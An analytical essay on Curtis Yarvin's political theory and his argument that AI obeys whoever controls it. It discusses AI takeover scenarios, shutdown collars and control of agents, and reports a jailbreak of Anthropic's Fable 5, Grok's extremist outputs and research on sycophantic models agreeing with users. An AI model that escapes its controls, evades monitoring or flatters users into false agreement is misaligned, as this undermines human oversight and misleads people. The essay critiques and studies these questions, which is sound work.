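# Curtis Yarvin's claim that the danger of AI lies in who controls it

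## Yarvin's theory of who holds power

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people who worry about it work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Curtis Yarvin, an American political writer who wants to replace democracy with a form of monarchy, thinks the danger lies instead in the political order that commands AI systems, and he denies that the systems threaten humanity by themselves. He makes this argument across various essays, interviews and a published chatbot transcript. It is hard to understand without the theory of power he worked out more than a decade before the current AI systems existed.

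Yarvin, born in 1973, is a software developer. In 2002 he began Urbit, a network of personal servers, and in 2013 he co-founded a company to build it, with money from Peter Thiel's venture fund. In 2007 he began writing about politics under the name Mencius Moldbug on his blog *Unqualified Reservations*, which launched a small anti-democratic movement called neoreaction. Since 2020 he has written a newsletter, *Gray Mirror*. According to Emptywheel's *The Beginnings of Curtis Yarvin*, he began it as a draft manual for the leader of a new regime. Steve Bannon, Vice President JD Vance and Michael Anton, a State Department official in the second Trump administration, have drawn on his work. He has also defended slavery as an institution and suggested that some races are more inclined to servitude than others. Five speakers withdrew from a programming conference in 2016 because he was scheduled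 to speak.

It is less clear how much Yarvin has changed anyone's mind. In a 2012 talk he proposed to "Retire All Government Employees", and in the New Yorker profile *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America*, Kofman (2025) saw a surreal version of his ideas in DOGE, the Trump administration's project for cutting the federal workforce. But The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* argues that he gave the technology right permission for ideas it already had. It is also hard to know which of his claims he would defend, because the home page of *Unqualified Reservations* warns visitors not to take everything there at face value, and quotes his remark that Daniel Defoe, like himself, "expects you to add your own salt."

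### Someone is always in charge

The theory starts from sovereignty, meaning final authority over a territory. Yarvin holds that every state has a sovereign, whether or not anyone acknowledges it. His slogan is "sovereignty is conserved", and Anomaly UK's *Conservation of Sovereignty* (2013), a neoreactionary blog post, distinguishes two things this could mean. The first is that someone is always supreme, so limiting the official ruler just makes somebody else the real one. The second is that several parties can each hold a piece of sovereignty, and the pieces always add up to the same total.

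Anomaly UK thinks Yarvin usually means that someone is always supreme, and applies this claim to the United States. The president has to obey the law, and the Supreme Court decides what the law is, so its nine judges stand above the president. The next question is whether anybody stands above the judges.

Yarvin uses the same regress to defend kings. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Yarvin writes of a king, "If someone appoints him, that man is King." He thinks splitting the job between several bodies does not help, because they will struggle until one wins.

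The argument depends heavily on that last step, which is a historical claim, not a logical necessity. Two powers can hold each other off for a very long time. If neither ever wins outright, nobody is sovereign in Yarvin's sense, and the slogan means only that the total amount of power stays constant, with no one holding all of it. American presidents, congresses and courts have contended for power since 1789. Yarvin answers that their struggle ended some time ago and that the Constitution does not mention the winner.

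### The Cathedral

In *A Formalist Manifesto*, his first post on the blog, Yarvin wrote that postwar Western states keep the symbols of democracy while civil servants and judges make almost all the decisions. In the passage, quoted on the Wikiquote page *Curtis Yarvin*, he argues that democracy appears to work because it is really "a mediocre implementation of formalism", his proposal that official titles to power should match the real ones. According to Vox's *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger*, he believes the president has "negligible power" against the permanent bureaucracy and the nonprofits around it. He does allow that some elected politicians have held real power. In a 2025 interview with The New York Times, he said that Franklin Roosevelt had demanded absolute power from Congress and taken it.

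But civil servants and judges have to get their idea of good policy from somewhere, and this is where the theory becomes distinctive. An authoritarian government, Yarvin argued in another passage that Alexander reproduces, "cares what its subjects do, not what they think." A democratic government needs consent, and consent depends on what people believe. So whoever has the standing to tell people what is true sits upstream of the voters, and of the officials too. He compares these teachers to the bishops of an established church, who can get a congregation to support a harmful policy by preaching that black is white. (In that passage the state gives the bishops their instructions. The theory as he usually presents it has the instructions flowing the other way.)

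Yarvin calls universities and the mainstream press "the Cathedral". He says they set acceptable opinion, and through it policy, without any central direction. Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022) quotes his shortest definition, "journalism plus academia". Emptywheel's *Yarvin Explains Why He's Writing* (2025) records that in 2007 he described the press and the universities as "essentially one large institution", with few internal ideological disputes and only marginal differences between campuses. Unqualified Reservations' *OL9* (2008), subtitled "how to uninstall a cathedral", gives his instructions for removing it.

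Yarvin uses selection to explain how thousands of separate employers could behave like one organisation without a head office. Ideas that add to the power of the people who hold them tend to win. Suppose two professors study the same social problem, and one concludes that the government needs a programme designed by experts, while the other concludes that no programme would help. Officials can use the first professor, and so can reporters, who now have a failure to expose and a remedy to demand. Nobody has much use for the second, and graduate students notice which of the two gets the grants and the phone calls. After fifty years of this at every university and newspaper, they will all lean the same way without having coordinated.

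This is why it is wrong to call the Cathedral a conspiracy theory. *The Red-Pill Pusher*, a hostile profile in Persuasion, describes it as informal, unselfconscious collusion. A defence of the idea on the blog Isegoria goes further, arguing that conspirators need secrets, whereas the press and the universities exist to inform the public openly and with authority. On this view, that role makes them the Cathedral, whatever their ideology. According to Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, Yarvin's novelty is that he combines anti-democratic theory with a computational picture of society. The selection story is a good example, because it has a pattern familiar to programmers, in which many machines each follow a local rule and settle on one answer without a master machine directing them.

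Other writers have since broadened the term "Cathedral". Harrington (2022), in the magazine UnHerd, also applies it to regulators, funding bodies and nonprofits, and cites as evidence the uproar when David Goodhart, a centre-right political writer, was appointed to Britain's equalities commission. As the term covers more institutions, it becomes easier to attribute any given decision to the Cathedral, but doing so becomes less informative.

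### Agreement and control

The selection story is the best part of Yarvin's theory, but he takes it too far. Such incentives clearly exist, and people who reject his politics can still think that experts overrate problems that call for experts.

People can agree because they have looked at the same evidence. Physics departments agree about nearly everything in the undergraduate syllabus, and no one concludes from this that physicists have been captured. Agreement on political questions is more suspicious, but it can also have other explanations. In an essay called "Why is Everything Liberal?", the political scientist Richard Hanania argued that institutions lean left because liberals care more about politics than conservatives do, so they donate more, protest more and put more pressure on employers. If Hanania is right, the lean can be explained without a hidden sovereign. Yarvin discussed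 that essay in Gray Mirror's *The frivolity of the pundit right*, as one of three that explore "the edges of the legitimate possible".

Even if these institutions shape opinion, they are sovereign only if they get their way against resistance. Academic economists have opposed tariffs about as unanimously as academics ever oppose anything, yet the United States raised tariffs steeply in 2025. A defender could reply that trade is a minor matter the Cathedral leaves to politicians, or that the press and the universities will prevail in the end. A more modest reply, close to the one on Isegoria, is that these institutions decide who counts as informed. That seems true, and it is a considerable power, but it is much less than final authority over a territory.

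Governments that openly attack universities and newspapers are the hardest case for Yarvin's theory. The second Trump administration has withheld research money from Harvard and other universities, which an elected official should not be able to do if the Cathedral is sovereign. In Kofman's profile, Yarvin answers that the assault is a "vibes coup", too feeble to last, and that a backlash is sure to follow without a full autocratic takeover. This is a respectable defence of the theory, and it implies that the universities and the press will recover their position once the hostile government goes. But Yarvin gives no date for the recovery and doesn't say how much lost influence would count against him. He had hedged in the same way in 2008, when he wrote of American populists, "Sometimes they win a little, but in the end they always lose."

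His recent writing is harder to reconcile with the theory. After the midterm elections of November 2026 he told Republicans that "we have only one remaining election", because a Democratic victory in 2028 would probably produce a permanent one-party state. In 2007, writing as Moldbug, he thought elections changed almost nothing. If the country has had the same real ruler under both parties, it is not obvious what a permanent Democratic government would change. He could say that an election would matter if the winner abolished the permanent government. That would explain his hopes for a Republican victory, but hardly his fears about a Democratic one.

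The quotation comes from the journalist Zack Beauchamp, who complains in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* (2026) that Yarvin makes enormous claims and then does not argue for them. Beauchamp notes that Yarvin offers no evidence that radicals have taken over the Democratic Party, and House Democrats had just backed the moderate Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker by 251 to 11. Yarvin also writes that "the Congress is the CEO of the executive branch", which Beauchamp contrasts with thirty years of growing presidential power. That line should bother sympathetic readers too, because Yarvin has at various times put civil servants, judges, professors and now Congress near the top, and a theory that someone is always in charge is weak if its author can keep changing who. Beauchamp's verdict that "there is nothing there" goes further than his evidence, because he examines two essays from 2026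 and not the original argument about the Cathedral, although Yarvin's habit of making large claims without arguing for them is an old one.

Alexander, who criticises Yarvin from nearly the opposite side, enjoyed the early blog, thought parts of it good, and accuses Yarvin of abandoning its ideas. The early Yarvin regarded right-wing populism as a disease of democracy, with Hitler as the standard example, and set out conditions that a movement had to meet before anyone should trust it with absolute power. Alexander counts sixteen conditions and says the Trump administration meets none of them. A few concern the corporate monarchy Yarvin then favoured; others are simpler, such as not having begun as a democratic political party and always telling the truth. Alexander says he has not found Yarvin explaining what changed his mind, but allows that Yarvin may feel bound to support whatever regime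 is in power. This criticism bears on how much weight to give Yarvin's present judgements about which rulers are safe, which matter a lot in an argument about who should command AI. It does not address whether professors and journalists rule America.

### Why technology companies would obey

If Yarvin's theory is right, the owner of a new way of reaching the public has less power than he appears to, even though he can silence a million users with one command. He hires from the universities and reads the same newspapers as his friends and the officials who might regulate him. A damaging investigation can drive off his advertisers and his best engineers in the same week. His easiest course is to find out what respectable people think and write his rules to match, without anyone ordering him to.

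Yarvin titled one of his essays *Big tech has no power at all*. The steps above show how someone who holds his theory could arrive at that title, by reasoning that a company able to act in only one direction is an instrument of whoever set that direction. These steps are an inference from his account of the Cathedral, not a summary of the essay.

If Yarvin's theory is right, competing companies should end up with much the same rules about speech, and their files should contain few instructions from outside. Similar rules would be some evidence for the theory, though companies with the same customers and the same lawyers might converge anyway. Finding few outside instructions would be poor evidence, because the same would be true if nobody controlled the companies.

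Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 was closer to an experiment. That spring, Harrington had described Twitter as a central place where elite consensus forms. Musk dismissed much of the old management and within a month restored Donald Trump's account, which the previous owners had banned in January 2021. Douthat (2022), a New York Times columnist, mentioned that Yarvin had a lot to say about the takeover, and thought it resembled a premodern struggle between clerics and a king.

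The new owner prevailed, at least inside the company. If a change of owner was enough to overturn the rules, then the earlier owners already had that power and either chose not to use it or never thought to. A defender of Yarvin can point out that the change took $44 billion and an unusually stubborn buyer, and that most executives are less stubborn. This is fair, but it replaces the claim of "no power at all" with a narrower one, that an owner with no strong views of his own will by default enforce the opinions of the people around him.

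The default version, in which owners merely tend to conform, is much more plausible. It means a determined owner can do with a model what Musk did with Twitter, provided the model follows the owner's instructions. If technology companies had no power, it would hardly matter which of them built the strongest model, since each would write the same opinions into it. Yarvin has pursued the complaint about opinions in a published transcript of a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's model.

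## The argument that an AI obeys whoever holds its controls

In two *Gray Mirror* posts of 2022, Yarvin argued that an AI system follows its owner's instructions, however intelligent it becomes. He was attacking Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the forum LessWrong, who has argued for about two decades that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Yarvin was provoked by a scenario in which an AI with internet access orders custom proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture becomes a factory for microscopic machines, which spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone in the same second.

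In *Do not punch rationalists* Yarvin gives two reasons for not believing any of this. He thinks extra intelligence brings less and less extra power, and he thinks AI systems are "natural slaves". Neither reason was new. One reader remembered him arguing against AI takeover the year before, and *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs*, a LessWrong survey of twenty blogs, records that the science blogger who writes Nintil endorsed a Yarvin essay on the subject in June 2021. A LessWrong member quotes what is probably the same essay in another thread, *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*. In the quoted passage, Yarvin writes that a person understands addition much better than a cat does, but a superintelligence doesn't understand it much better than a person.

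*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that academics have seldom developed the case against existential risk from AI at length. Most of the scrutiny of Yarvin's version has therefore come from online comments, some of them good.

### How much intelligence can buy

Yarvin claims in *The diminishing returns of intelligence* that the smartest living people are already close to the point where more intelligence adds little. He argues that an infinitely intelligent machine would be more useful than they are, but would not have the near-magical powers Yudkowsky attributes to it.

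In Yarvin's first example, an AI tries to get control of some servers by persuading a system administrator to help. The administrator will act only on messages he understands and doesn't find weird, and he will take an email from his boss more seriously than a stray line in a log file. What he understands and trusts therefore limits which messages could work, and making the AI smarter does not add to them.

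This is true, but it proves less than Yarvin wants. Two chess players choose from the same legal moves, and the better player still wins. Criminals of ordinary intelligence often fool administrators with emails that seem to come from the boss. An AI also doesn't have to be unusually persuasive to have an unusual effect. When Hanania published his own argument about diminishing returns, a reader asked him to imagine talking to a million people at once, with the same effect on each as talking to one.

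Yarvin borrows a better example from the physicist Richard Feynman. Nobody has seen the Emperor of China's nose, and somebody asks an AI how long it is. The AI could study his relatives' DNA and old portraits and make a better guess than any person, but the emperor's doctor could get a more accurate answer with a pair of calipers. Yarvin uses the same reasoning against the microscopic machines. He argues that nobody can simulate matter accurately enough to design them on a computer, so an AI would have to build them, watch them fail and try again, which takes "a great deal more than one email".

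I think this is the strongest argument in either post, though it mostly concerns speed and secrecy.

 

An AI that needs the nose measured can ask the doctor to measure it. One of Hanania's readers agreed that the need for experiments probably rules out a takeover within a day, but pointed out that an AI could do terrible damage with what people already know. Intelligence also helps in finding new ways to measure things. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from their light. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives a version of this reply, using the example of a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it cannot imagine ladders, arrows or helicopters.

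Yarvin's last example is a high school. He reasons that an AI that could take over the world could surely take over something much smaller. He imagines a brilliant freshman who wants to be homecoming king and to control the curriculum and the staff, and who builds an AI that shares his goals completely. Yarvin thinks the freshman would obviously fail.

He probably would if he had only one clever adviser. But software can run fast and in many copies, and this point changed the Nintil author's mind. On 14 June 2022 he amended his endorsement of Yarvin's earlier essay. He still believed in diminishing returns and an unpredictable world, but he now asked readers to picture all of Google working a hundred times faster, with no need for meetings. That would outdo any group of people even if no single copy were smarter than a person. He added that he no longer knew exactly what he had been endorsing.

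The claim that people are near the top of the curve has become less plausible. Yarvin wrote in 2022 that machine-learning systems could barely multiply three-digit numbers. A reader answered that most people can't either without pen and paper, and that an AI able to hand such work to simpler programs might be far more powerful. Models now write and run programs to do such sums. Yarvin also wrote that few patterns would be left to find above the level of a very smart human, because our civilisation has already done so much analysis. A reader of *The diminishing returns of intelligence* pointed out that humanity went thousands of years without the logarithm, so a useful pattern can go unnoticed for a very long time. Chess is a fair test of the claim, since people studied the game for centuries and programs now easily beat the best players.

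Protein folding is a more useful example than chess. A contributor to the LessWrong thread noted that an AI system had solved it after people had tried very hard and failed. In *Do not punch rationalists*, Yarvin answers that the system, AlphaFold, only found the tricks that evolution already uses to fold proteins, and can't handle any other kind of protein. He may be right about its limits, but those tricks are patterns that people hadn't found. An AI's advantage may lie in discovering such patterns, and his cat comparison measures only understanding.

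Computer security is closer to what Yarvin and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Yarvin suggests that if a program could roam the internet taking over servers, somebody would already be trying it. People do try, but they are limited by their skill and patience. The reader who mentioned the logarithm expected a superintelligence to outclass human hackers as the best chess programs outclass chess masters. Returns to intelligence may diminish eventually, but Yarvin's argument only works if they do so at about the human level, which didn't happen in chess.

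### The exploding collar

Yarvin uses Aristotle's term "natural slave" for anything that is easy to enslave and keep enslaved, regardless of its intelligence. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature because they could follow reasoning but could not deliberate for themselves. Yarvin compares every computer program to a human born with an exploding collar around his neck. He argues that whoever has the code to the collar is the master, even if the slave is 10,000 times smarter.

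The earlier essay made a more physical version of this argument, according to the summary in the LessWrong thread. People can act in both the physical and virtual worlds, while an AI can act only in the virtual one, which needs electricity from the physical one. People can therefore cut off the AI's electricity, and the AI has no comparable control over them.

Yarvin's practical proposal is to limit the requests that a model can send to websites. A browser loads a page with a GET request. Ordering a book or booking a flight normally takes a POST or PUT request, which changes something on the site's computer. Yarvin notes that developers can train a model on a stored copy of the web, so that it never touches the live one. If that isn't enough, they can let it send only GET requests. The model could then read everything without changing anything, so it couldn't, for example, email a protein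 laboratory.

Readers objected that GET requests are harmless only in theory. One wrote that plenty of badly designed sites let GET requests make changes, and that some server somewhere will surely send an email in response to one. Another recalled a serious flaw that went unnoticed for years in widely used open-source software. The same reader complained that Yarvin had argued a year earlier that computer security was basically solved, and now wanted the AI to break it with only GET requests.

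Yarvin more or less conceded the point in *The diminishing returns of intelligence*. "My friends, you are right and I was wrong," he wrote, but added that in spirit the reverse was true. He accepted that some servers must be vulnerable to the right GET request, but argued that infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding them.

This concession weakens his argument more than he admits. In the first post, the collar was supposed to hold however smart the slave was. Now it holds because the slave can't be smart enough to find the weak spot, so his argument about obedience fails if his argument about intelligence does.

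Being able to stop a machine is also different from being obeyed by it. The collar lets its owner halt the program but not make it do what he wants, and it helps only if he notices that something is wrong. Yarvin himself says that a very intelligent program is a black box to its user, and that "the smarter it is, the blacker the box". An owner who cannot tell what the program is doing would have trouble knowing when to press the button.

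The economist Robin Hanson argues more carefully that owners would test an AI thoroughly and catch bad behaviour in time. *Contra Hanson on AI risk*, another LessWrong post, replies that developers don't know what their models can do during training, or for some time afterwards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems, without first solving alignment, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes. Yarvin's collar is a cruder version of the same idea, because he treats control as nearly automatic.

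### How the collar has held

Writing in 2022 about giving an unintelligible program the power to deploy real resources, Yarvin asked, "Who would do this? Why?" In 2026, many companies do this because a program that can only read web pages can't book a flight. Businesses use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, to write and run code and to work inside company systems. One of Yarvin's readers had anticipated this and asked whether AIs were never to be released into the real world.

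In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames negligence at OpenAI for an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He suggests that the company may have felt pressure to do well on a benchmark before selling shares to the public, but he puts more weight on its faith in superintelligence. The attack was nowhere near a takeover, and Newport fears "cyber mayhem" of this sort more than catastrophe. Yarvin could accept Newport's explanation, since it puts the fault with the people in charge. But their carelessness does little to support Yarvin's argument if that argument was that AI is easy to control.

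As Yarvin said, developers could keep a model from changing anything on the live internet. But he was wrong to think this precaution so obvious that everyone would take it, because customers pay for agents that can act.

The power to shut systems down remains, and it is important, but it may not stay easy to use. A contributor to the LessWrong thread thought Yarvin's account of the balance of power would hold at first and weaken as AI became embedded in the economy and in politics. A company that had handed most of its work to agents could still switch them off, but doing so would halt much of its work.

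### From obedience to human control

In the two posts, Yarvin states that whoever holds the code is the master, that there is no AI risk, and that the political order is a greater danger to humanity. People often credit him with the further conclusion that if a machine always obeys, its power belongs to its master, so the stronger the machine, the more it matters who the master is. This is the natural conclusion to draw from the collar, but he doesn't draw it in either post. The step that connects his claims, that AI makes bad rulers more dangerous, is a reconstruction.

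One of Hanania's readers comes closer to stating the argument, asking why an AI that can develop deadly viruses and break into computers wouldn't do so on human orders. Humans already include dictators, terrorists and mass shooters.

Yarvin's view of intelligence counts against this conclusion. In his high school example, the freshman's AI is perfectly obedient, yet the boy still can't take over the school. If that is right, a dictator with an obedient AI isn't much more dangerous than a dictator without one. Anyone who locates the danger of AI in the people who control it has to keep the claim that an AI obeys its controller and give up the claim that an obedient AI adds little to its controller's power.

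That version is easier to defend than the one Yarvin wrote. Machines can far outperform people at particular tasks while their owners can still turn them off, though the owners can't count on being obeyed. A thief or a disloyal employee who has the code can use the collar as easily as the rightful owner can, and most of the people an AI might harm don't have the code.

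## Whether AI safety rules are political censorship

Whoever controls a chatbot decides how it answers questions about abortion or immigration. Many American conservatives believe that companies make these decisions on behalf of the left and then call the result "AI safety". The phrase covers three different kinds of work. Developers write content policies, which are rules on what a model may say, refuse or qualify, and some of those rules concern politics and offensive speech. They also build safeguards against misuse, so that a model won't help somebody make a virus or break into a bank. And they try to keep autonomous systems under control, for instance by preventing an agent from switching off the software that monitors it.

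Evidence that a company's rules on political speech are slanted is not evidence that its other precautions are political. A model can be entirely fair to both parties and still explain how to make nerve gas, while another might refuse to discuss nerve gas but lecture conservatives about their vocabulary.

Anthropic's June 2026 releases include an example of a barrier against misuse. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, Mythos and Fable 5 were the same model, and Fable 5 was the public version, with strict limits on biology and computer security. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, says Fable passed dangerous-looking requests to an older model. Barriers like these sort requests by subject, regardless of the user's politics.

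AI safety rules and political censorship overlap at the edges. A refusal to explain how to grow anthrax limits what people can read, and a company could define "harm" broadly enough to cover unpopular opinions. So a critic who calls safety rules censorship needs to identify the specific rule they object to.

### What Yarvin calls ideological

In his 2022 posts about AI risk, Yarvin accuses nobody of censorship. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence* he writes that nobody researching the subject is "in any way a conscious charlatan", because people that clever could find easier ways to be charlatans. He thinks they need a mission and have picked a mythical one, and he suggests that others might respect their belief as a religion. He is harsher in *Do not punch rationalists*, where he accuses rationalists of using a "Jedi mind trick" to raise money for alignment research, but his complaint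 there is about bad reasoning and wasted donations.

His remarks on chatbots were friendly at first. When Raskin asked him about ChatGPT in *Interview with Curtis Yarvin*, he called it a wonderful "boilerplate generator" that he had no use for. By February 2026 he was using Claude heavily in his software company. In an interview with Peter McCormack, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he says he still has to "hold Claude's hand" on unfamiliar problems, though it does in two hours what used to take weeks. He expects it to replace his lawyers, and he worries about what translators and graphic designers will do for a living.

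That interview came a month after he published "Redpilling Claude", in which he accuses the model of having left-wing politics. His accusation is about the opinions Claude expresses by default, so it is a complaint about content policies. He doesn't claim in these posts that AI safety as a whole is censorship, though his theory of the Cathedral could easily be extended that far.

### "Redpilling Claude"

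Yarvin published a long conversation in which he tries to "redpill" Claude. The term is internet slang, from the film *The Matrix*, for showing someone a truth that respectable opinion hides.

Early in the transcript, Claude objects to the word "woke". This is the transcript's best evidence of a political default, since a conservative would hear the objection as a correction of his manners. Another explanation is that Claude was following Anthropic's published guidance to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where it can, and "woke" is loaded. The objection would show a double standard only if Claude did not object to equally loaded words from the left.

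Yarvin then argues, roughly, that today's progressive politics is the old American left under a newer name, because nobody ever dismantled the old left's organisations and networks. Claude eventually agrees with the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group that Robert Welch founded in 1958 because he believed communists had penetrated American government and public life.

Continuity is a weak argument, because institutions can survive while their beliefs change completely. Puritans founded Harvard to train ministers. In his early blog posts, Yarvin traced modern progressivism back to those Puritans, and by that method the same professors would count as both Calvinists and communists. The agreement with the Birchers is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on which of their claims a person or chatbot is agreeing with. Decoded Soviet cables later confirmed that Moscow had sources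 inside the American government in the 1940s, but Welch went on to call President Eisenhower a communist agent.

At the end, Claude expresses doubt about the agreement it has just given. Yarvin was more confident. The technology site Decrypt reported that he concluded he could turn a "leftist" model into an open-minded one by putting large parts of an earlier conversation into its context window, the text a language model can use when writing its next reply.

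This works, but for a reason that undermines what Yarvin wants to prove. The context window includes the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. After many pages of Yarvin's argument, the reply that best fits the text is one that agrees with him. Training adds to the effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading assistants tended to adjust their answers to the user's stated views, and that the people who rate answers during training sometimes preferred a well-written agreeable answer to a correct one.

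A patient socialist might have led Claude just as far in the other direction. To find out, someone would have to run many conversations that push Claude towards opposite conclusions with arguments of similar quality, and count how many turns each took. If Claude accepted socialism after five turns and monarchism only after fifty, that would be good evidence of a political lean. One conversation with one determined user can show the tone Claude starts with and how readily it agrees, but it can't show that Claude has a fixed ideology or who put it there.

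The ease of the conversion counts against a fixed ideology. If Anthropic tried to make Yarvin's views unsayable, it failed. Yarvin could fairly reply that most people never spend an afternoon arguing with a chatbot, so they see only its default answers. That is a good reason to measure those answers properly.

### How far the models lean

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) provides the best evidence that ordinary people notice a slant. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models and collected about 180,000 judgements of the answers from some 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats saw this too, though less strongly than Republicans. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

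Perceptions of slant are hard to interpret, because an accurate answer can look slanted if the facts favour one side. *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025) instead checked which way models' texts leaned, using 2.49 million writing requests on 212 political issues, generated from templates based on real requests. The models were very similar to each other, and on a subset of American issues they were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones.

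The companies' own tests have produced much more favorable results. In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from heated liberal to heated conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, such as dismissing the user's view or presenting only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any. It also found that heated liberal prompts led to more bias than heated conservative ones, a difference that a single transcript can't establish.

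Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair was the same request made from opposite political sides, such as an essay in favour of Democratic health policy and one in favour of Republican health policy. A version of Claude graded whether both requests got the same depth and effort. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

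These results can all be true, because a model may write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when asked an open question about policy. But the companies chose the tests and the graders, and they have since replaced the models, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use in late 2026. Independent researchers have less reason to favor anyone, so their finding of a moderate left lean is more reliable.

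Yarvin could also fairly object that these tests all measure the distance between Democrats and Republicans. If the range of acceptable opinion is itself the problem, a chatbot can score 100 percent and still treat a monarchist as a crank. Claude surely favours democracy over monarchy by default, but so do nearly all American voters, so it is odd to blame the preference on a faction.

### Where the lean comes from

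A model's political leanings could come from its training text, from the people who rate its answers, or from rules the company writes. Yarvin's theory fits the first two best. He told McCormack, in the Singju Post interview, that "the left is not run by some cabal" and that incentives drive it. If professors and journalists write much of the serious prose on the internet, a model trained on that prose will reflect their assumptions.

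The evidence suggests that what happens after this first stage matters more. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Base models, which have learned from text but haven't yet been trained as assistants, scored near the middle on average, but their answers were often incoherent, so that average may only reflect noise. Rozado also showed that a modest amount of extra training on selected texts could push a model to the left or the right.

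Human raters also appear to influence the opinions models express. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people than base models did. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies hire careful people to reward answers that seem helpful and inoffensive, and these raters have their own ideas of what is offensive.

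In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using data that was meant to be apolitical. The models still came to prefer left-leaning statements, and larger models did so more strongly. A progressive might say that the truth leans left. It's also possible that left-wing statements resemble the true ones in style, or that the models had already picked up the preference in their first round of training.

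In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Vikings and American founders because the company had tried to make its pictures of people more varied without accounting for historical context. Public ridicule led Google to suspend the feature within weeks. A written policy caused the slant in this case, but the broader political lean of AI models probably has several causes, and nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes.

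### When the owner leans the other way

Elon Musk set up xAI partly to build an alternative to what he considered woke chatbots, so his Grok models are a useful test of the Cathedral explanation. At first they support it, because Musk had money, motive and full legal control, and his chatbot still sounded like other companies' chatbots. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, people perceived xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's.

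In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media", an objection much like Yarvin's. In early July xAI instructed Grok to assume that opinions from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and apologised, blaming a code change that had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. On 10 July Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix this answer, and by the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

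The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions. By 11 July, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. An owner can therefore change a chatbot's politics in days, but not precisely. These results fit the weaker version of Yarvin's theory better than his claim that technology companies have no power.

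The federal government started pushing in the same direction on 23 July, when President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an especially destructive ideology and uses the Gemini pictures as an example. Developers can satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their instructions to the model, and the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

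The order is milder than its title, but it still uses government money to influence what chatbots say about politics. It also shows how hard neutrality is to define, because it singles out one side's doctrine as the standard example of bias, which a neutral rule would not do. Even if Yarvin is right that such pressure won't last, a company choosing its content policy in 2025 had to please officials who wanted less progressive answers as well as employees who may have wanted more progressive ones, and Yarvin's explanation accounts only for the employees.

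The same administration has restricted AI on security grounds. In June 2026 it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after somebody found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both models. Masnick reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. He adds that venture capitalists who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful models cheered when President Trump did it. The decision had nothing to do with progressive speech rules, and the administration, which campaigns against woke AI, evidently regards barriers to misuse as a separate matter.

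### Denied access and outside inspectors

The worry about censorship doesn't depend on Yarvin's theory of the Cathedral. A few companies supply chatbots to a very large number of people, and a small slant repeated across their conversations could have more influence than an obvious one in a newspaper. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar policies and divide up a city budget with the help of a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. People who used these chatbots moved towards their slant, even when it went against their own party.

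A company can also refuse to serve a customer at all. Kendal (2026) writes about this in *Claude shows the future*, a column for the conservative outlet The Blaze. He compares the danger to the years when social media companies hid or stopped paying conservative commentators, and says he has now seen a real example with AI. He argues that AI leaders themselves describe their products as the basis of the future economy, and that if they are right, a lawful group that can't use the tools because of its views loses much more than an audience, because it has to compete with rivals who can do the same work faster and for less money.

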